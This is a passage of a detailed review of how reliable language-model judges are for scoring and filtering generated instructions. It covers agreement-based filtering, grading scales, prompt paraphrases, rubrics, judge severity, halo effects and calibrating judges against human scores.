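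When two judges must both accept an item, one advantage of shared errors is that fewer good items are lost. If each judge wrongly rejects 20% of good items, 64% of them pass both judges when the errors are independent, and 80% pass when the errors coincide.

Under this rule, each error a small model makes could discard a good item, so pairing one with a leading model is risky even though their errors overlap least in the table. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the small models were right only about 66% of the time on average, against 89% for the leading ones. The overlap is low partly because the small models make so many errors of their own.

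### When agreement between judges is useful

Some researchers use agreement between judges to build rubrics, with apparent success. In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) generated 14,450 yes-or-no criteria for judging financial reports. They kept only the 25.5% on which GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with each other on all ten reports for the same query.

To justify this rule, they had three financial analysts also apply some of the criteria, for 4,052 verdicts each. Average kappa was 0.694 between a model and an analyst and 0.622 between two analysts. The comparison is fair because both figures are for pairs of individual raters, and it shows that the models agreed with the analysts more than the analysts agreed with each other. When the models were unanimous and so were the analysts, the two groups gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time. But that figure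 leaves out the hard cases, since the analysts were split on 569 of the 3,436 verdicts on which the models were unanimous.

If judges must be unanimous on every report, a good criterion has more chances to fail as the number of reports grows. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, estimate that if judges err independently at the rate implied by the 25.5%, only 6.5% of criteria would pass with 20 reports and 0.4% with 40.

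They replace the rule with a score for each criterion. They treat each answer as a trial in which the judges either all agree or don't, and estimate the probability that they agree. Statisticians call this a Beta-Bernoulli model. Before seeing any verdicts, it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the judges then agree on $a$ out of $n$ answers, the estimate is

$$\hat q = \frac{1+a}{2+n}$$

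This is the same as adding one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement, which keeps small samples from looking too certain. A criterion with agreement on 9 out of 10 answers scores 10/12, or 0.83, while 8 out of 10 and 2 out of 2 both score 0.75. Only the first criterion stays at the strictest threshold of 0.80. The score requires no human labels, and Chen and colleagues advise using it with at least three judges.

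They tested it against human labels on JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with scores from practising lawyers. Kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the human labels was 0.604 before filtering, 0.661 for criteria scoring at least 0.50, and 0.743 for those scoring at least 0.80.

The judges' verdicts stayed the same, but they agreed better with people after the researchers removed criteria on which the judges disagreed with each other. The researchers don't report how many criteria remained on this benchmark. A criterion's score correlated with its human agreement at only 0.127, so the score is a poor guide to whether the judges will agree with people on any single criterion. The judges also remained more lenient than the lawyers, giving positive verdicts 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for the human labels.

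Even the human labels may not be a good measure of quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to each task at three intended levels of quality. Ranking the answers by lawyers' rubric scores gave an average rank correlation of 0.150 with the intended order, while ranking them by lawyers' pairwise comparisons gave 0.908. Rank correlations vary a lot with only three levels per task, and the gap was smaller for individual judgments, with rubric scores favouring the answer intended to be better 54% of the time and direct comparisons 67%. The rubrics may also have rewarded qualities other than the ones the researchers varied. Still, a model judge that agrees more closely with human rubric scores isn't necessarily more accurate at identifying the better answer.

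These results are compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' because judges can differ from people for two reasons. If a criterion is so vague that everyone interprets it differently, the judges also disagree with each other, and filtering by agreement removes it. But if the judges share a misunderstanding of the criterion, they agree with each other and not with people, so filtering keeps it.

Suppose a rubric has 100 criteria, of which 60 are clear, 30 are vague and 10 are misunderstood by all the judges. The judges match people on 95% of verdicts for the clear criteria and 60% for the rest, or 81% overall. Dropping the vague criteria raises this to 90%, an improvement much like Chen and colleagues'. But the misunderstood criteria now make up 14% of the rubric instead of 10%, and measuring the judges' agreement with each other doesn't reveal which ones they are. Chen and colleagues acknowledge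 that shared errors can inflate the consensus they rely on.

Mukherjee and colleagues' figures fit this account. Their judges agreed most, both with each other and with people, on task quality and least on the health scores. So if three judges give the same instructions different specificity scores, the definition of specificity probably needs rewriting. Even if their scores match, people still have to score a sample to check that the judges are measuring specificity as intended.

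## What changes when the scale or the wording of the prompt changes

A check of a judge's scores covers one model, one prompt and one scale. If the dataset maker later switches from five points to ten, or rewords a definition, the check may no longer apply. Several studies have measured how much such changes affect the scores.

### The range of the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six models score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Each student and model scored every item three times, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students used the different scales in separate sessions, about a week or more apart. The models ranged from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2.

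The first two columns of figures below show how reliable each panel's average score was on the 0-to-5 scale. The other columns show how well the two panels' averages agreed, as an intraclass correlation (ICC) for absolute agreement.

| Task | People's reliability | Models' reliability | Agreement, 0–5 | Agreement, 0–10 | Agreement, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
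| Toxicity | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Truthfulness | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| News summaries | 0.930 | 0.573 | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| All 150 items | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Across all items, people and models agreed most on the 0-to-5 scale and least on the 0-to-10 scale. The experiment didn't test five-point rubrics, though, because raters could use fractions on every scale. A 3.5 out of 5 expressed the same judgement as a 7 out of 10, and with one decimal place a 0-to-5 scale has 51 levels. The experiment therefore tested the numeric range, not the number of levels, and it doesn't show whether a judge that must answer with a whole number does better with five options or ten. Starting at 0 also changes what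 a pass mark means, since a 4 is 80% of the way up a scale from 0 to 5 but only 75% of the way up a scale from 1 to 5.

The advantage of the 0-to-5 scale is also small. A rough 95% interval around 0.853 runs from 0.80 to 0.89, which includes the results for the other two scales, though the comparison is somewhat more precise than that because all three scales used the same items. Most of the dip on the 0-to-10 scale came from the six men on the human panel. Their agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751, and the reliability of their own average from 0.904 to 0.836. For the six women, agreement with the models fell only from 0.831 to 0.805, and their own reliability hardly changed. The models were slightly more reliable on the 0-to-10 scale than on the other two, so the weak result for that scale may reflect how a few students used it rather than how LLM judges behave.

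Li and colleagues also reran two of the judges at different settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Gemini's agreement with people on the 0-to-100 scale was 0.704 at one setting and 0.784 at the next, a bigger gap than any between the scales in the pooled results, although they conclude that temperature made little difference. The choice of judge mattered more. On the 0-to-5 scale, agreement with people was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral.

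Li and colleagues also converted all the scores to a common range and calculated how well each model's scores for the same items agreed across the three scales. The average ICC was 0.949 for toxicity but 0.740 for MT-Bench, where Mistral's was only 0.479. They conclude that changing the scale can change how a judge applies the rubric. This may be right, but the judges ran at a high temperature and didn't score any item twice on the same scale, so some of the inconsistency could be random.

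### What the pooled figures hide

The six models were nearly interchangeable on sentence similarity, where their reliability was 0.969. On news summaries it was only 0.573, while people reached 0.930. The models' pooled reliability of 0.944 does not show this difference between tasks.

The human panel had twice as many members, which makes its average more reliable, but that explains only part of the gap. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of a single rater on summaries at about 0.53 for people and 0.18 for models. On sentence similarity, single models were slightly more reliable than single people, at 0.84 against 0.79.

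Pooling the six tasks hides this because their typical scores differ. A harmless sentence scores near 0 for toxicity, while a decent summary scores 3 or 4 out of 5. Pooling simple and chained queries, or queries in 29 languages, carries the same risk.

Agreement between the human and model panels was 0.582 for summaries and 0.905 for sentence similarity, even though the average gap between their scores was about half a point out of 5 on both tasks. Summaries differ less in quality than pairs of sentences differ in similarity, so an error of the same size changes their ranking more. The summaries still differed enough for people to rank them consistently.

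Some scoring errors were large enough to matter for any pass mark. One summary of a football report attributed the winning manager's ripped trousers to the opposing manager. People scored it 1.69 out of 5 on average, while the models scored it 4.10. Li and colleagues found that the worst disagreements on all three scales were over items that depended on one such detail, and changing the scale won't help a model that has missed the mistake.

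The 0-to-10 scale did best only on MT-Bench. The benchmark's own judging prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10, so the models may have had more exposure to that range. Chance is another good explanation, because with 25 items an ICC of about 0.5 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.15 to 0.75. The same uncertainty applies to the results that favour the 0-to-5 scale on individual tasks. This experiment does little to justify changing scales, and dataset makers have good reason not to compare average scores from datasets that used different scales.

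### Rewording the question

Researchers have tested prompt wording more thoroughly. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3 Opus write four alternatives to each existing judge prompt they used. Five models then scored the same items with all five versions, across 12 datasets. The researchers treated the five versions of each prompt as five raters and calculated Fleiss' kappa for each model.

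The researchers set the temperature close to zero to limit randomness. When a model scored 100 items five times with an unchanged prompt, kappa averaged 0.89. With five different prompts, it averaged 0.40 across the eight qualities below, though the paper gives 0.24 elsewhere without explaining the difference. At a temperature of 0.7, kappa was 0.39 even with an unchanged prompt, so a high temperature may be a bigger problem for dataset makers than wording.

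Subasic and colleagues describe the alternative prompts as paraphrases. People who compared pairs of prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average. That rating is consistent with real differences between the prompts, and the printed prompts do differ in some ways.

| What the judge scored | Average kappa | Range over the five models | How the five prompts differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether evidence supports an answer (1–5) | 0.69 | 0.55–0.90 | Close paraphrases |
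| Whether an answer is correct (1–5) | 0.47 | 0.20–0.85 | Close paraphrases |
| Whether a reply is specific to the conversation (yes/no) | 0.39 | 0.23–0.55 | Close paraphrases |
| Whether a reply conveys the same content as a reference (1–5) | 0.39 | 0.23–0.54 | Same question, but only two prompts describe all five scores |
| Whether a reply is interesting (yes/no) | 0.39 | 0.15–0.55 | Some ask for "captivating" or "compelling" replies |
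| Whether a reply is understandable (yes/no) | 0.31 | 0.15–0.60 | One asks whether it is "easy to comprehend" |
| Quality of an open-ended answer (1–10) | 0.28 | 0.20–0.42 | Each names different qualities |
| Quality of a reply (yes/no) | 0.26 | 0.16–0.41 | Unclear, since the paper prints no dialogue prompts under this name |

Among the reworded prompts, those for open-ended answers most clearly change what the judge is asked to assess. One tells the judge to consider accuracy and completeness, another names clarity, usefulness and appropriateness, and the original lists six qualities, including creativity. An accurate but dull answer should score differently under these prompts, so a low kappa doesn't show that the judge is faulty. The ten-point scale can also lower kappa, because Fleiss' kappa counts a 7 and an 8 as a complete mismatch. The wording for interest and understandability changes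 the standard more subtly, since a reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend.

The three remaining sets contain real paraphrases, and their scores still changed much more than they did with a fixed prompt. In the first two sets, the judge also saw evidence or a correct answer. The third set, on specificity, had an average kappa of 0.39. It is the closest to scoring instructions because the judge had nothing to check the reply against.

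Consistency across paraphrases varied widely between models. On correctness, GPT-oss-120B had a kappa of 0.85 across paraphrases, almost as high as with a fixed prompt, while Qwen3-VL had 0.20. This is a reason to test the particular model being used as a judge. None of the five models is close to the best of late 2026. The paper tested one later model, GPT-5.1, but only for agreement with GPT-4o, not for consistency across wordings.

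Subasic and colleagues argue that people are steadier than models. Ten freelancers rated 650 items using the same sets of prompts, with at least three people per item, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.80. However, the researchers say they normalised the human figures to run from 0 to 1, and they don't give the formula. If they linearly rescaled kappa's usual range of −1 to 1, 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary kappa of 0.60, which would still be above the models' average, but by much less. An older study of annotation guidelines, which they cite, found a drop from 0.81 to 0.72 after rewording, and this is probably a better guide to how people react.

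### Which wording to choose

No version of the prompt was reliably best. On three datasets with human scores, the original ranked third or fourth of the five versions by correlation with those scores, but the best version's correlation was at most 0.02 higher. No feature of the wording, such as calling the judge an expert or insisting on an output format, consistently made the models agree more with one another.

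This means that two prompts can be equally good overall and still keep different items when used to filter a dataset. On the scales with more than two options, fewer than three out of five prompts produced the same score for 41% of items. Much of a filtered dataset could therefore depend on which of several reasonable prompts its maker used.

Averaging the scores from five versions of the prompt gave correlations with human scores of 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54 on the three datasets, compared with 0.44, 0.49 and 0.49 for the best single version. Subasic and colleagues prefer to keep a score only when more than half of the prompts agree on it, which gave 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55. But this rule discards the items on which the prompts disagree, which are likely to be the hard ones, so the comparison with averaging isn't fair. The rule may still suit a dataset maker who has more queries than they need.

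Rewording a prompt may affect the ranking of systems less than the selection of individual items. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models by the average score judges gave their answers. For one set of open-ended dialogue answers, all five prompts produced the same ranking, even though they named different qualities and their scores for individual answers agreed poorly. For factual questions, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third depending on the paraphrase. The models' averages may have been so close on those questions that a few changed scores reordered them. A study like Knipper and colleagues', which compares the writers of classroom questions, could therefore produce the same ranking after a change of wording that would greatly alter which items a filter keeps, as long as the writers differ enough.

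### What anchors and definitions add

Zhang and Zhu's judge prompt for the ITC dataset gave a one-line definition of each dimension but omitted the anchors that appear in their appendix. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024), later published at AAAI 2025, suggests how much this omission mattered. The researchers gave judges three levels of guidance. The generic prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5. The second prompt added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality", and the third added a definition and a description of each score. The researchers tested 34 criteria from eight datasets and calculated Pearson correlations between the judges' scores and human scores.

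| Judge | Generic prompt | Name of the criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, then the strongest judge, naming the criterion helped and the full rubric added almost nothing. The two weakest models, both small, gained more from the full rubric, while Phi-3 did worse with it. All of these models are now obsolete, but the pattern makes sense because a capable model's default interpretation of "fluent" is usually close to the rubric's definition.

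The rubric helped more with unusual criteria. On one set of stories, with criteria such as how far the plot obeys common sense, the average correlation rose from 0.273 to 0.340 when judges got the full rubric. On news summaries it rose only from 0.369 to 0.376. The correlation for harmlessness rose from 0.749 to 0.928, but for insightfulness it fell from 0.444 to 0.339. A detailed description can therefore also lead a judge away from what the human raters had in mind. "Practicality" in ITC is probably more like the unusual criteria, since the word alone doesn't tell a judge whether it means that a query is realistic or that it can be carried out.

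For some qualities, perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, correlated more strongly with human scores than the judges' scores did, even though it needs no prompt. On readability, its correlation was 0.731, compared with 0.341 for judges given the full rubric. On fluency, the correlations were 0.430 and 0.312.

An anchor is mainly meant to fix what a 4 means, and a Pearson correlation can't measure that. The full rubric could have brought GPT-4 Turbo's scores much closer to the human level without raising its correlation at all. So the experiment shows that anchors did little to improve strong judges' ranking of the items, but the published correlations can't show whether anchors made a fixed pass mark more accurate.

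### When there is a correct answer to compare with

In Lin's exam experiment, the judges stayed consistent on twelve questions when they had no detailed criteria, but not when they had no official answer. Lin measured absolute agreement, which would have been lower if one judge had scored higher than another overall. Lin used no human raters, so we can't tell from the results whether the judges' scores were right.

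On the five questions where the answers clearly differed in quality, Lin measured how far apart the judges scored the answers. Without the official answer, the judges still separated answers to a mathematics question and a civics question as well as before, presumably because they could work out the solutions themselves. On the questions where they needed the official answer, the spread of scores shrank to about a third of its earlier size, and good and bad answers received similar scores. Longer reasoning had made little difference when the judges had the official answer, but without it, judges that reasoned longer stayed closer to their original scores.

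Three of the twelve questions were essays for which the examiners publish no official answer. The judges' scores for the six models' essays differed by at most 0.04 of full marks, whether the judges had a guide with as many as 26 levels or no guide at all. Without human scores, there is no way to know whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

Generated instructions are mostly like those essays. An exam question has a correct answer, but a judge has no correct weather query to compare other queries with. "Will it rain in Lyon on Friday?" and "Should I pack a coat for Oslo next week?" share hardly any words, and both may be good. Even a real user's query isn't a reference in Lin's sense, because a generated query can differ from it completely without being worse.

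Some dimensions have something that can serve as the official answer. For specificity, it is the list of details that the API requires. Iskander and colleagues had ChatGPT check instructions against that list, and it did far better than when it simply answered whether an instruction was specific. For a graph problem, a program can search for a second valid answer. For a question written from a document, the judge can look for the answer in the text. Where no list exists, a judge might attempt the task, as Lin's judges apparently did with the mathematics question. If it can't write the API call without inventing a date, the query is missing a date. Naturalness and realism have nothing comparable, and a longer description of each score is unlikely to make up for it.

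### Rubrics that models write

Writing rubrics takes time, so some researchers have models do that too. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, tested this with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, each received a description of a task and wrote criteria for it, usually five to eight, with definitions and scales. The models then used their criteria to score 50 items from each of four datasets: chat responses, casual dialogue, news summaries and biomedical summaries.

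The criteria look sensible. Relevance was the most common, followed by coherence, accuracy, engagement and clarity. When the models saw only the task description, between 67% and 92% of their distinct criteria matched something in the human-written rubric for the same dataset. These match rates are limited evidence of quality because GPT-4o decided what counted as a match, including for its own criteria, and the rates don't measure how many of the human criteria the models left out.

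Siro and colleagues also had models apply each other's rubrics. For casual dialogue, agreement was good, with an ICC of 0.73 to 0.81 when several models used Llama's criteria, and from 0.40 for creativity to 0.78 for depth when they used GPT-4o's. For biomedical summaries, there was almost no agreement, even on familiar criteria such as clarity, where the ICC was −0.02 with Llama's definition and 0.04 with GPT-4o's.

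They conclude that each model has its own "evaluation dialect" that other models only partly understand. Their results with human-written rubrics suggest a simpler explanation, because agreement depended much more on the material than on who wrote the rubric. With the human criteria, the models' ICC was also low on the same biomedical summaries, between 0.10 and 0.31, and on dialogue it was 0.55 to 0.75, no better than with Llama's criteria. Biomedical summaries are hard to judge without expert knowledge, and the 50 summaries may also have been similar in quality.

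Agreement with people followed the same pattern. With the human rubrics and no examples, the models' scores correlated with human scores at 0.77 to 0.81 on dialogue and −0.09 to 0.30 on biomedical summaries. The dialogue figures are inflated. GPT-4o's correlation across all criteria was 0.81, but its correlations on the separate criteria ranged from 0.32 for naturalness to 0.72 for overall quality. Since 0.81 is higher than any of these, it can't be their average and must come from pooling criteria with different typical scores.

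*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a harder test by checking whether a model-written rubric leads to the right decision. It uses 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the one they preferred. The researchers favoured pairs that would mislead a careless judge, for example because the worse response was much longer or better formatted. For each instruction, two experts each independently wrote a list of yes-or-no requirements without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the lists.

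Judges with no rubric picked the better response about 40% to 50% of the time, no better than chance. Judges that first wrote their own rubric reached about 58%. Accuracy was 27 percentage points higher with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones, so the judges could evidently apply good criteria when given them. According to Zhang and colleagues, models handle requirements that the instruction states but often miss those it only implies. For example, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon, and a walking tour for elderly people should include places to rest. The gains shrank steadily as the models wrote more criteria.

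The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, since these pairs were chosen to be difficult. But it fits the results on anchors and official answers. Judges gain little from a longer description of the scale and a lot from information about the particular item. The requirements in RubricBench were specific to each instruction, while the criteria in GER-Eval were general ones for a whole dataset. Models can produce general criteria easily because most tasks call for relevance and clarity.

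A model asked to write a checklist for queries to a currency converter would surely include a requirement to name both currencies, but it might leave out one that excludes future dates. Someone who knows the service could add that requirement once and apply it to every query about that API. For a dataset the size of ITC, this would still mean checking 3,571 lists, but that is far fewer than the 44,198 queries.

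## Strict and lenient judges, and how to correct their scores

Two judges can rank instructions almost identically and still keep very different numbers of them at the same cutoff, because one scores everything lower. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured these differences in severity. Twelve language models scored 2,377 student essays, three times each, and the study fixed its hypotheses before collecting the data.

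Of these essays, 977 are Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Its rubric has five dimensions worth 0 to 200 points each, for a total of up to 1,000. The other 1,400 are in English, from a 2012 scoring competition called ASAP, and two trained raters scored each one. These are some of the results on the Portuguese essays:

| Judge | Average score compared with people's | Correlation with people's scores |
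|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The correlations of all 12 judges lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points, equivalent to almost 0.9 of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone choosing a judge by correlation would have picked Opus 4.6 without learning that it scored 147 points below people.

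The human scores come from websites where students submit practice essays, and nothing is known about the raters. They may have been generous, so "189 points too low" is less certain than the 219-point gap between the judges, which doesn't depend on the human scores. On the English essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the difference, but the standard deviation of severity was also 8 to 15 times as large for the judges as for the raters.

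### What carries over to instructions

The exact figures don't carry over to instructions, and they barely carry over from one set of essays to the other. Between the Portuguese and English essays, the judges' severity relative to people shifted by between −0.84 and +0.42 human standard deviations. Asking for one overall score on the Portuguese essays, instead of five separate ones, shifted it by almost as much. Rewording the rubric largely preserved the order of judges from strictest to most lenient in Portuguese, but not in English. Severity therefore depends on the combination of model, rubric and material, so a dataset maker has to measure it on their own instructions.

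It is also hard to guess whether a judge will be stricter or more lenient than people. All but one of Sunkavalli's judges gave the Portuguese essays lower scores than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev and three language models also scored lower than people on six of seven datasets with graded scales, including chat replies. But the judges that Chen and colleagues tested on legal tasks were more lenient than the lawyers.

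A judge can also be strict with some items and lenient with others. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points higher than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Part of this difference is due to chance, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that people happened to score too low, and any second rater will tend to score those higher. To remove this effect, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by the first human rater's score and compared the judges with the second rater. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets, but they didn't on the third, and they stretched it on the fourth.

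### Separating quality from severity

If two judges score the same items, the difference in their averages shows which is stricter. If they score different items, the stricter-looking judge may just have received a worse batch. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the quality of the items and the severity of the judges together. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, write it for a scale from 1 to 5 as

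$$\log\frac{P(\text{score}=c+1)}{P(\text{score}=c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

The left side is the log-odds that a judge gives an item the higher of two neighbouring scores. On the right, $\theta_i$ is the quality of item $i$, $\rho_r$ is the severity of judge $r$, and $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of scoring well on dimension $d$. The threshold $\tau_c$ is the difficulty of the step from score $c$ to $c+1$.

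For example, suppose an instruction has a quality of 2, the dimension has a difficulty of 0, and the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For a judge with a severity of 0, the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are $2 - 0 - 0 - 0.5 = 1.5$. Combining the log-odds for all four pairs of adjacent scores gives this judge a 92% chance of scoring the instruction 4 or 5. The chance is 68% for a judge with a severity of 1, and 30% for a judge with a severity of 2. The strictest and most lenient judges in Sunkavalli's audit were 2.72 units apart on this kind of scale.

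The model can separate the effect of a strict judge from that of a bad batch only if the judges are linked by shared items, either directly or through other judges. When every judge scores every item, the model adds little. It ranked Sunkavalli's judges in the same order of severity as their plain averages did. Both ITC judges scored every query, so Zhang and Zhu could have found the stricter one by comparing the two judges' average scores.

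Fitting the model is still useful for testing whether a judge has a single severity. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models answer ten questions about each of a set of social media comments, from whether the comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. All nine rated the comments as more hateful than the median human rater did. But in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, severity differed significantly from that model's general severity. The models were especially likely to call a comment hate speech and generally less likely than expected to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence, so a single correction for all dimensions would have been wrong in both cases.

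The thresholds should rise along the scale, since a 5 is meant to be harder to get than a 4. For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models' thresholds were out of order, so at least one answer in the middle of the scale was never the most likely one. The nine models still agreed well about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. Judges can therefore agree without using the five points as five steps, and out-of-order thresholds are worth checking for wherever a rubric doesn't describe the 2 and the 4.

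Correcting for severity doesn't make judges and people agree about quality. Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to human scores and to scores from 17 small open language models for 1,600 news summaries. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. With just the seven largest language models and the three expert raters, the rank correlation was much better, at 0.69, but still far from perfect. They also measured how far the scores for each summary and dimension strayed from the fitted model's predictions. These deviations correlated at only 0.15 between judges and people, and the largest ones were mostly on different items. Sending people only the items on which judges disagree would therefore miss many that people find hard.

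### Scoring the same item several times

When 12 judges each scored the same responses ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the judge's own most frequent score, according to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. Averaging several calls is an obvious remedy, and Sunkavalli's data show how much it can achieve. The variance of the Portuguese scores divides up as follows:

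| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays and essay topics | 14,552 | 60% |
| Judges' general severity | 4,048 | 17% |
| Judges' severity on particular topics | 245 | 1% |
| Judges' reactions to particular essays | 3,471 | 14% |
| Differences between repeated calls | 1,877 | 8% |

Averaging $k$ calls to one judge divides only the last variance by $k$. The typical distance between one judge's score and the score an average judge would give is therefore

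$$\sqrt{4048 + 245 + 3471 + \frac{1877}{k}}$$

This is 98 points for one call, 92 for three and 88 for an unlimited number. Repeating the call makes the score steadier, but nearly all of the error is specific to the judge and recurs in every call.

Comparisons with people support this. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from the human scores than the two trained raters were from each other. On the first set, its typical error was 0.85 points, while the two raters typically differed by 0.63.

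Sunkavalli ran the judges at a temperature of 0.7, and the resulting randomness accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between calls, depending on the judge. Setting the temperature to zero removes that part of the variation without repeated calls, and it changed no judge's average by more than 9 points. Repeated calls are still useful for items close to the pass mark, where a change of one point decides the outcome.

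### Halo

To estimate halo, researchers use a model like the one above to predict each score from the item's quality, the judge's severity and the dimension's difficulty. They subtract the prediction from the actual score to get a residual, then calculate how strongly a judge's residuals on one dimension correlate with its residuals on the others. If a judge scores one instruction a point higher than predicted on both clarity and specificity, and another a point lower on both, its general impression of each instruction may have influenced all four scores.

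The model allows each item only one level of quality, so if some instructions are clear and specific but badly phrased, their residuals for clarity and specificity will rise together even with a perfect judge. A halo figure therefore means little without a comparison, and Sunkavalli had planned one with trained raters. The judges' residuals correlated at 0.26 on average on the Portuguese essays, and the trained raters' at 0.15 on two of the English sets, so the judges seemed to show more halo.

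That comparison mixed two languages and two rubrics. Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score the English essays on the same dimensions as the human raters, and the result reversed. On one set, the median judge had a halo of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people. On the other, the median judge had 0.37 and the people had 0.53 and 0.59. No judge on either set exceeded the person with more halo, so there is no credible evidence that the judges had more halo than trained people.

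It is too early to conclude that the judges had less halo than the people, and Sunkavalli regards the question as open. When the model was fitted to human scores alone, the same people had residual correlations of at most 0.26 on the same essays. Fitting it to 11 judges and two people together probably raised the human figures artificially, because the judges then largely determine each essay's estimated quality. When a person likes an essay more than the judges do, all of that person's residuals for the essay rise together, which looks like halo even if it is just a different opinion.

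The evidence that separate calls for each dimension reduce halo is stronger than the evidence for the comparison. When six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 essays this way, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six. ITC's judges gave five scores in one response, so separate calls might have helped there too, although less halo doesn't guarantee that each score is closer to what people would give.

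### Rubric interference

Scores given together can also affect each other in less regular ways. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts on criteria shown one at a time with its verdicts on the same criteria shown in a list. On medical conversations with up to ten yes-or-no criteria, the open model Qwen3-32B changed 11% of its verdicts. Every verdict stayed the same in 36% of the conversations. This is roughly what to expect from an 11% change rate, since ten verdicts that each have an 89% chance of staying the same will all do so about 30% of the time.

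Five-point scores were less stable. On FLASK, a set of general requests with just three dimensions, the four models tested changed 28% to 39% of their scores. Random variation can't explain this, because the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated an evaluation. Reordering the criteria also changed the verdicts, and so did adding criteria from a different conversation. On a set of scientific questions scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's average shift grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

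In one FLASK example, a model gave a response 3 for comprehension and 3 for factuality when it judged them separately, but 4 and 2 when it judged them together. The average is the same, so a filter based on it would treat both results alike. A filter that rejects any response with a 2 would discard this one when the criteria were judged together. Halo makes scores more alike, but here they moved apart, so a low halo figure doesn't rule out interference between the criteria.

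In another example, from Sachdeva and Boudol's survey, reversing the order of the ten questions so that genocide came first made four of the nine models significantly more reluctant to rate comments as hateful. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers fell by almost half. Asking each question in a separate call left the models in much the same order of severity (rank correlation 0.85), though MiniMax M2.5 shifted considerably.

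Judging each criterion in a separate call isn't always more accurate. On the medical conversations, two of the four models agreed better with GPT-4.1's verdicts when they judged criteria separately, and the other two when they judged them together. Judging them together may help because some criteria inform others. Separate calls have the practical advantage that adding or dropping a criterion can't change the other scores. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, they cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as judging the whole rubric at once.

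### Calibrating a judge

Calibrating a judge against an anchor set takes five steps:

1. Draw 30 to 100 items at random from the unfiltered pool.
2. Have several people score each item with the judge's rubric, without seeing the judge's scores, and average their scores.
3. Run the judge on the same items with exactly the prompt, scale and temperature of the main run.
4. Calculate the correction, and test it on some human-scored items that played no part in the calculation.
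5. Keep all the scores, and run the judge on the anchor set again whenever the model, prompt or rubric changes.

The simplest correction is an offset, which adds the difference between the human average $m_H$ and the judge's average $m_J$ to every score. A linear correction also adjusts the spread, using the standard deviations $s_H$ and $s_J$:

$$x' = m_H + \frac{s_H}{s_J}\,(x - m_J)$$

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) recommends this version, with a fixed anchor set of 32, for new judges of conversations.

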